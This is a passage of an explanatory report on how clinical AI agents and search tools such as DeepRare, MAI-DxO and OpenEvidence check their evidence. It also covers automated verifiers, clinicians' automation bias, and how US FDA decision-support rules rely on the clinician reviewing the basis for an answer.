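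The answering model scored 74.6% when trained directly on the same questions, higher than with any of these rules. The counterfactual method has the advantage of leaving the answering model unchanged.

### Re-examining a list of candidate diseases

DeepRare, the rare-disease agent, uses more than 40 tools and can use a patient's genetic data as well as their symptoms. Before it ranks candidate diseases, it re-examines them against the evidence it has gathered. It reaches level 3 in that respect, but its best-known quality score does not measure this re-examination.

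According to *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), the 95.4% expert agreement that Zhao and colleagues reported measures the accuracy of references. Ten specialists reviewed 180 cases, with three raters per case. The score is good evidence at levels 1 and 2, but a reference can be accurate without helping to choose between the top two diseases on the list.

*The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* introduces a system for that narrower task. Given two rival diseases, the system traces the evidence on each feature that might separate them. The paper does not compare the system's accuracy with DeepRare's, because ranking one disease among 3,134 and explaining a choice between two are different skills. A doctor would need both, since this system can't help if the right disease is not one of the two.

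Outside assessments of DeepRare are cautious. BMJ's *Reasoning Based AI in Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2026) calls it a conceptual advance whose effect on patients "remains to be proven". *Artificial intelligence in central nervous system autoimmune diseases*, a review, recommends using such systems for now to find evidence and rank hypotheses, not to diagnose on their own. Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy*, report that older software for diagnosing rare diseases still outperforms language models, so developers should compare their systems with that software as well as with each other's.

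### Ordering a test and using the result

Microsoft's diagnostic orchestrator, MAI-DxO, can obtain new findings by choosing which questions to ask and which tests to order, and it decides when to give a final diagnosis. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) tests it on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, rebuilt to reveal the findings in stages. The benchmark scores the diagnosis and adds up the estimated price of everything the agent ordered.

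MAI-DxO has a language model play a panel of doctors, one of whom challenges the leading diagnosis and suggests tests that could disprove it. This is level 4, and MAI-DxO comes closest of the systems here to closed-loop verification. For the methotrexate patient, the challenger could propose a blood count, and the panel would have to reconsider if the result were normal.

The orchestrator was four times as accurate as experienced physicians and spent less on tests. The comparison somewhat overstates its advantage, because the physicians worked without colleagues, search engines or reference works, which most doctors would turn to with cases this unusual. The cases also all have a confirmed and remarkable diagnosis, so the result doesn't show how often the orchestrator would order needless tests for patients with ordinary illnesses.

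*AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2026) tested how diagnostic accuracy changes when an agent has fewer chances to ask questions. A simulated doctor questions a simulated patient and requests examinations from a third agent. GPT-4 diagnosed 52% of cases correctly with 20 exchanges, but only 25% with 10. Allowing 30 lowered accuracy slightly. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may need fewer questions, but the drop shows how much a diagnosis can depend on information the agent has to request.

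An agent can also receive a result without using it. Schmidgall and colleagues instructed some of the simulated doctors to show common human biases. With cognitive biases, such as favouring a recently seen diagnosis, the average accuracy of Mixtral, an older open model, fell from 37% to 29%. In some conversations, it fixed on that diagnosis and ignored symptoms the patient mentioned later. Such an agent has access to level 4 evidence but fails the second condition of closed-loop verification, because the findings cannot change its answer.

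### Where automated verifiers fail

A verifier can share the errors of the model it checks. In Han and colleagues' system, the proposer, the verifier and the answering agent all use the same language model. If that model had wrongly learned that methotrexate and trimethoprim are safe together, all three might accept the combination unless a retrieved passage corrected the error.

Developers can check a model's steps with fixed rules. *Beyond Outcome Verification* does this for assessing the risk of bias in medical studies, where published guidelines set out the decision path. Models trained with these rule-based checks scored up to 6.5% higher on F1 than models rewarded only for the outcome. Fixed rules cannot inherit a language model's misconceptions, but they only work for steps that someone can write a rule for. Calculating a clinical score follows a fixed formula, but deciding whether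 a drug reaction or a virus caused a patient's symptoms usually does not.

Verifiers also can't find evidence that their sources lack. Han and colleagues' verifier is meant to flag a claim with missing evidence as uncertain instead of rejecting it. That is reasonable, but the system must then either let uncertain claims through or discard some that are right. CuraView made the second mistake when it flagged a true sentence as unsupported because the record only implied that the patient had received fluid through a drip.

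The hardest error to catch is a true statement that does not apply to the patient. An agent could state that the methotrexate level in Pathak's patient was below the usual danger threshold, cite a source that gives the threshold, and pass levels 1 and 2. The statement is correct, but the threshold is a poor guide at arthritis doses. To catch this, a verifier would have to check which patients the threshold was meant for. Han and colleagues have their agents store the conditions under which each lesson applies and the cases where it fails, but do not report how often this prevents a misapplied fact.

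False alarms may make up a larger share of a verifier's alerts in practice than in tests, because tests plant errors more often than they really occur. Suppose a verifier catches 91% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of sound sentences. If 15% of sentences contain an error, about 76% of its alerts are right. If only 1.5% do, the figure falls to about 22%. The lower error rate is realistic for some uses. Ye and colleagues cite an earlier study in which clinicians found invented content in 1.47% of 12,999 sentences from clinical summaries. Doctors who see mostly false alarms may stop reading the alerts.

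The computation needed is modest by comparison. HYPER adds two model calls and two searches to each question. CuraView costs about four US cents per patient with a commercial model, although that model caught only 74.5% of the planted contradictions. The fine-tuned model that caught 90.9% runs on a hospital's own hardware. Level 4 checks, however, take money, time and sometimes blood from the patient, and a clinician has to decide whether the result would be worth it.

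A level 5 system would follow patients to see whether its diagnosis was right, and none of these systems does. The Munich records span 25 years, so they must contain the outcomes of many earlier decisions, but Moll and colleagues scored the agent against what experts concluded from the record, not what later happened to the patients.

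## Search tools in clinical use and the clinician's check

The systems in the last section test an answer with software or with new findings from the patient. Commercial search tools rely mostly on a clinician to read the answer, look at the sources and decide whether they apply to the patient. *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* (Palmer, 2026) reports that hundreds of thousands of US doctors use such tools. Companies promote them as safer than general chatbots, which are prone to making things up.

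### What clinicians ask

In October 2026, JAMA published the first large study of how clinicians use one of these tools, OpenEvidence. Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues analysed the questions US clinicians sent it between January 2024 and June 2026. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* gives rounded totals of 950,000 clinicians and 270 million questions. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026), an essay on the study, gives 952,008 clinicians, including 556,200 physicians, and about 271 million questions. Monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265.

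Just over half of the questions (51.9%) were about clinical decisions. *OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language article on the study, reports that 33.1% of physicians' questions were about treatment and 13.9% were about diagnosis. It notes that most published tests of these tools use diagnostic cases or examination questions, so the tools' reliability in choosing a treatment or dose is largely unknown.

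The share of questions outside the clinician's own field ranged from 35% to 88% depending on the specialty, and was highest in emergency medicine. Common Sense Family Doctor's *How are clinicians utilizing AI to answer medical questions?* (2026) adds that 70% of surgeons' questions were about nonsurgical topics. Doctors can have such questions without working beyond their competence, since emergency doctors treat every kind of illness and a surgeon may have to manage a patient's diabetes after an operation. But doctors are less likely to notice a wrong answer on a subject they know less well.

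Physicians within ten years of graduation were the heaviest users relative to their share of the workforce, followed by residents and fellows. These doctors have had less time to gain the experience that would help them catch an error.

Patel and colleagues measured use but did not assess whether the answers were right, whether clinicians found them useful or whether they affected patients' care. A language model sorted the questions by purpose and topic, so some may be in the wrong category. Three authors work for OpenEvidence, and the JAMA Network licenses content to the company.

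In a press release about a different study, OpenEvidence argues that repeated use is a demanding test of quality, because physicians don't return to tools that fail them. About 90% of users return from one month to the next. However, a doctor can have good reason to return to a tool that is fast and usually right, and may never find out when it was wrong. The editorial published with the JAMA study similarly says that "engagement is not evidence of patient benefit".

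Speed probably explains much of the appeal of search tools. Common Sense Family Doctor describes an observational study from around 2000, in which 103 family physicians had 1,101 questions during patient care. They looked for answers to only 36% and spent an average of less than two minutes on each. In a 2022 study of 31 physicians, online resources could answer 93% of clinical questions, but 32% took more than five minutes, which is too slow during a consultation. A tool that answers in seconds solves this problem, but a doctor who then reads the sources properly loses much of the time saved.

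### What is public about how the tools search

*OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of eleven early studies, describes OpenEvidence as a retrieval-augmented generation system that draws on curated sources and cites them explicitly. According to Pharmacy Times (2026), OpenEvidence's partners include Cochrane, the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, the *New England Journal of Medicine* and the JAMA Network. AusDoc's *‘Irredeemable flaws’* describes OpenEvidence and a competitor, UpToDate Expert AI, as drawing only from clinical sources.

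According to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*, the companies have not disclosed the design of either tool, the language models behind them or the training methods. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether either tool searches once or in a loop, or whether its developers used reinforcement learning to train it to search. The rise in unsupported claims after outcome-only training and the gains that researchers report for trained search agents may not apply to these products.

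### Real references and misapplied research

In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave OpenEvidence 150 standard prompts and examined all 4,979 references it returned. They confirmed none of the references as invented. Most of the references were recent and from influential journals, and three abstracts had attribution errors.

This is a strong result at level 1 of the scale in the last section, where the only test is whether a source exists. Lotan and colleagues did not test whether the references supported the claims, which is level 2. The number of references also makes the doctor's check harder. With an average of 33 per prompt, a doctor who had five minutes could spend about nine seconds on each.

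WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026), a notice from a library association, describes a study by a five-author team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The team reviewed the published research on OpenEvidence, then ran specific questions about drug treatment to show where its answers and summaries were inaccurate.

UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) describes two of OpenEvidence's errors. In one answer, the tool recommended a dangerously high dose of a heart medication. In another, about managing a miscarriage, it summarised research that did not apply to the question. Jessica Bergsbaken, who led the study, advises clinicians to use such tools alongside other resources.

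The team chose its questions to demonstrate errors, so the study can't show how often they occur. It does show two kinds of error that a clinician would have to catch in different ways. A pharmacist could check the dose against the drug's official label in a minute or two. The reference for the misapplied research would look sound, so a doctor would need to read enough of the paper to see which patients and treatments it covered.

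OpenEvidence has since added a feature called EvidenceGrade. Pennic (2026) explains in *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI* that the feature rates medical literature using GRADE, a widely used framework for judging how much confidence to place in a body of evidence. The ratings run from A (strong) to D (minimal), so a doctor can see when an answer depends on weak studies. But a large, well-run trial can get a high rating even if its patients differ from those the doctor is asking about, as may have happened with the research in the miscarriage answer.

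A search tool could mislead a doctor even when it cites a good source, for example by giving the danger threshold for methotrexate levels, which is a poor guide at the doses used for arthritis. Portincasa, Khalil and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care*, call this risk "apparent transparency". Citations make an answer look evidence-based even when it takes the evidence out of context or omits contrary findings.

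### General models against clinical tools

In June 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a comparison of two clinical tools with three general models. Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas at Austin used three sets of questions. The first two were 500 questions from MedQA and 500 from HealthBench:

| System | MedQA (% correct) | HealthBench (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
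| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 |

Claude and OpenEvidence differ by only three questions on MedQA. The gaps on HealthBench are much larger, but *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that a panel of three AI models graded the answers. Peer reviewers also objected that general models may have seen the test questions and answers in training.

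The team responded by adding a third set of 100 questions based on real queries from physicians. Twelve physicians graded the responses for correctness, completeness, clarity and safety. Three of them judged each response, without knowing which system had written it. The general models again did better than the clinical tools, both on average and on most individual questions. The clinical tools performed about as well as the AI summary at the top of a Google search.

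This last result is the best evidence in the study because neither contamination nor a biased AI judge can easily explain it. But Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who was not involved, told Spichak that judging whole responses favours general models because they write more fluently. A physician rating 100 answers may also not open the references, which are supposed to be a strength of the clinical tools.

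Both companies rejected the findings. UpToDate objected that the study used a small sample, could not be reproduced by others, and lacked a rigorous clinical standard for a right answer. The researchers had released their grading guide and some sample questions, but not the full set. OpenEvidence asked the journal to retract the paper. It alleged that the researchers had an undisclosed conflict of interest because it had refused their request for access to its software to build a competing product. Oermann said the team stood by the study and had disclosed its relevant interests as the journal required.

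Other comparisons have favoured OpenEvidence. Spichak describes a later preprint in which it beat the general models. The authors had no affiliation with the company, but OpenEvidence helped design and carry out the data collection and paid the physicians who judged the answers. *Battle of the Bots* tested 15 tools on 126 questions about bone and joint infections, and OpenEvidence and Microsoft Copilot ranked highest, just ahead of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those general models are older than the ones in the *Nature Medicine* study.

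All of these rankings go out of date quickly. Bruce (2026) reports in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* that OpenEvidence released three new models to US clinicians in September, three months after the *Nature Medicine* paper appeared. The general models have also changed.

The comparison can't show whether searching helped or hurt the clinical tools, because nobody outside the companies knows which language models the tools use. The scores could come from a strong model held back by poor retrieved passages, as GPT-5.4 was in Kim and colleagues' tests, or from a weaker model with good retrieval.

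Some doctors divide the work between the two types. Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at a medical research centre, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence to look up simple facts such as a drug dose, and a general model for a second opinion on a difficult case. That seems sensible because a dose is easy to check against a label, but the doctor would still need to make the check, since the most dangerous error the Wisconsin team found was in a dosing question.

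### Whether clinicians reject wrong advice

The clinician's check works only if clinicians accept good advice and reject bad advice. Researchers can test this by giving clinicians both kinds. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion despite contrary information.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* identifies a study by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest experiment. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating.

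| Radiologists | Correct suggestion (%) | Wrong suggestion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 |

When the suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced readers misread more than half of the mammograms, although they had all the evidence they needed to disagree in the image in front of them.

Real products may be wrong less often than the study's 12 times in 40. If inexperienced readers were just as easily misled by a system that was wrong 2% of the time, their overall accuracy would be 78.5%, compared with 61.7% at the study's error rate. That average would look fine even though four in five patients with a wrong suggestion would still get a wrong rating. Readers might also trust a more reliable system more, and so catch even fewer of its errors.

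*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another review, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals. It reports that correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely, which presumably refers to the odds, since a probability above 10% can't rise tenfold. Incorrect advice made the professionals less accurate than they were with no advice. The review also reports that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong advice more often, and that people defer more when an answer is harder to check. Both findings matter for OpenEvidence because of who uses it most and how many of those users' questions fall outside their field.

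Citations should make an answer easier to check, but they can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In the study of false reliance described earlier, physicians resisted far fewer wrong answers when citations appeared to support those answers. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that visual or written reasons for an AI's decision don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

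Doctors don't seem to discount advice just because it comes from a machine. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice* (2026) reports a randomised study in which internal medicine faculty adopted recommendations at almost the same rate whether they thought the source was AI or a human specialist. Equal trust is reasonable if the advice is equally good, but doctors usually consult a specialist because they can't settle the question themselves, so they are poorly placed to judge whether it is.

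Clinicians can also make the opposite mistake of ignoring good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial that randomly assigned 50 physicians to work through written cases with or without a language model. Those with the model had a median score of 76%, against 74% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it. Many of the physicians with access to the model must have failed to ask it the right question or to use its answers.

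A trial with real patients found no sign of over-reliance. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested a chatbot that patients used before seeing a specialist. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not. It did little better than guessing, so the physicians were evidently not copying the chatbot's text wholesale. Diagnoses, test orders and treatment plans did not differ significantly either. But the researchers did not plant wrong advice, so the trial doesn't show what the physicians would have done with it.

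The timing of advice may also matter. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised simulation study, physicians received suggestions while they were still questioning the patient and forming hypotheses. The study found a sign of over-reliance. A suggestion this early could lead the doctor to premature closure, even if the software is still evaluating other diagnoses.

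None of these experiments measured how often doctors in everyday practice open the sources behind an answer, and the JAMA study only counted questions, which can't show this either. A company that operates a search tool could measure it by recording which links its users follow, though a doctor who opens a paper may not read the relevant part.

### When US rules leave the check to the clinician

The clinician's check also has a legal role in the United States. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some software as medical devices, but a 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts software that supports clinicians' decisions if it meets four criteria. The FDA explains how it applies these criteria in its nonbinding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) is a transcript of the 29 January version.

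To be exempt, software must:

1. not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart tracing
2. display or analyse medical information, such as test results, guidelines and studies
3. support or provide recommendations to a healthcare professional, without replacing that person's judgement
4. enable the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so as not to rely primarily on the software

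Under the fourth criterion, the exemption depends on the clinician's check. The FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how the software works, what data it relies on and how well it performed in validation studies. It also recommends that the output include relevant facts about the patient and identify any that are missing.

Two of the FDA's examples show how this applies to tools that search the literature. The first, which is exempt, recommends cancer drugs based on a database of clinical studies. It explains how it selected the studies, provides the full reports, summarises the strength of each one and identifies those that best match the patient. The second, which the FDA would regulate as a device, does much the same for depression but doesn't provide the full reports or identify the best matches.

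The FDA says software for urgent decisions does not meet the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. It adds that automation bias gets worse under time pressure. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency has not explained which decisions count as time-critical, and lists AI among the subjects that the guidance largely does not address.

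The methotrexate case shows how functions that use the same medical knowledge could be classified differently under the FDA guidance. The table compares four possible functions with the closest examples in that guidance. The comparison is only an analogy, because the FDA has not ruled on such a tool.

| Function | Closest FDA example | FDA's position on the example |
|---|---|---|
| Warns that the two drugs interact | Notices about drug interactions | Exempt if the clinician can review the basis |
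| Suggests tests for mouth ulcers and fever | A ranked list of tests based on symptoms | Exempt if the clinician can review the basis |
| Offers marrow suppression as the only likely diagnosis | A single diagnosis for the clinician to review, when others are highly improbable | The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules |
| Assesses the risk of toxicity and indicates urgent treatment | Software that does this for digoxin, a heart drug | Regulated as a device |

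The third row is the hardest for a search agent. A single diagnosis is acceptable if the alternatives are highly improbable, but an agent that stops too early has not established that they are. Without a blood count, a viral infection remains a serious possibility for the methotrexate patient. An agent could present marrow suppression as the only reasonable diagnosis because it never looked for another. A fever with a possible shortage of white cells is also urgent, so the tool might fail the fourth criterion anyway.

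The legal test concerns what developers intend the software to make possible. A tool could meet it by giving clinicians everything they need for a proper review, even if most never do one. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), another law firm's analysis, describes the 2026 changes as incremental and notes that they leave this framework in place.

### Reviewing dozens of steps

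The FDA's examples describe software that bases its recommendations on something fairly simple, such as a guideline or a set of matching studies. An agent can base its recommendations on a long sequence of steps. Tongyi DeepResearch averaged about 27 tool calls on a sample of medical puzzles, and GPT-5.2 made about 38 requests per case in the colon cancer task.

A clinician can't review all of that during a consultation, and checking a few steps at random is a poor substitute. If one of 27 steps is wrong and the clinician checks five, the chance of finding it is 5 in 27, or about 19%. A clinician who checks only the references in the final answer can't see which searches found nothing or which passages the agent read and left out.

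The FDA recommends that developers avoid information overload by putting the most important information first and making further detail available. It also expects the description of the basis for an answer to include all material information. Giving the clinician a search agent's complete trajectory would therefore not be enough. The recommendations suggest a short account of the evidence that determined the answer, linked to the trajectory.

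For the methotrexate patient, that account might have four parts:

- The two drugs together can suppress the bone marrow (Medsafe's notice).
- Mouth ulcers and fever are warning signs of this.
- A viral infection could cause the same symptoms.
- The record contains no blood count taken since the patient started the antibiotic.

A doctor could read this in well under a minute. The last line is the most useful because it shows that the diagnosis is still untested and gives the test to order. Even an accurate citation could not provide this information, because it concerns something missing from the patient's record. An agent trained only to support its claims would also have no particular reason to include the third line.

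The agent would probably write the summary itself, and if it missed a contradictory passage while reasoning, it may miss it again when summarising. The doctor would then be reviewing the agent's own selection of the evidence, which is hardly an independent review. A separate program could compare the summary with the trajectory and flag omissions, although automated verifiers also make mistakes. Ordinary software can do some of this work without a language model, such as listing every query, showing which passages the agent retrieved but did not cite, and checking the record for a blood count after a given date.

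Portincasa and colleagues recommend that agents in healthcare log their intermediate steps and make their sources and tool use traceable. They also want a human to authorise any action with clinical consequences. A hospital can use the log afterwards to find out why an answer was wrong, but if no doctor reads it during the consultation, it can't protect the first patient who receives that answer.

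Developers could test whether clinicians can review an agent's work. They could give doctors finished trajectories, some with a planted fault such as a misapplied study or a missing test result, and record how many faults the doctors found and how long it took. They could also compare a full log, a short summary and a plain list of references to see which helps most. The FDA acknowledges that some developers may need usability testing to show that they meet the fourth criterion, but it does not specify how many errors clinicians should be able to catch.
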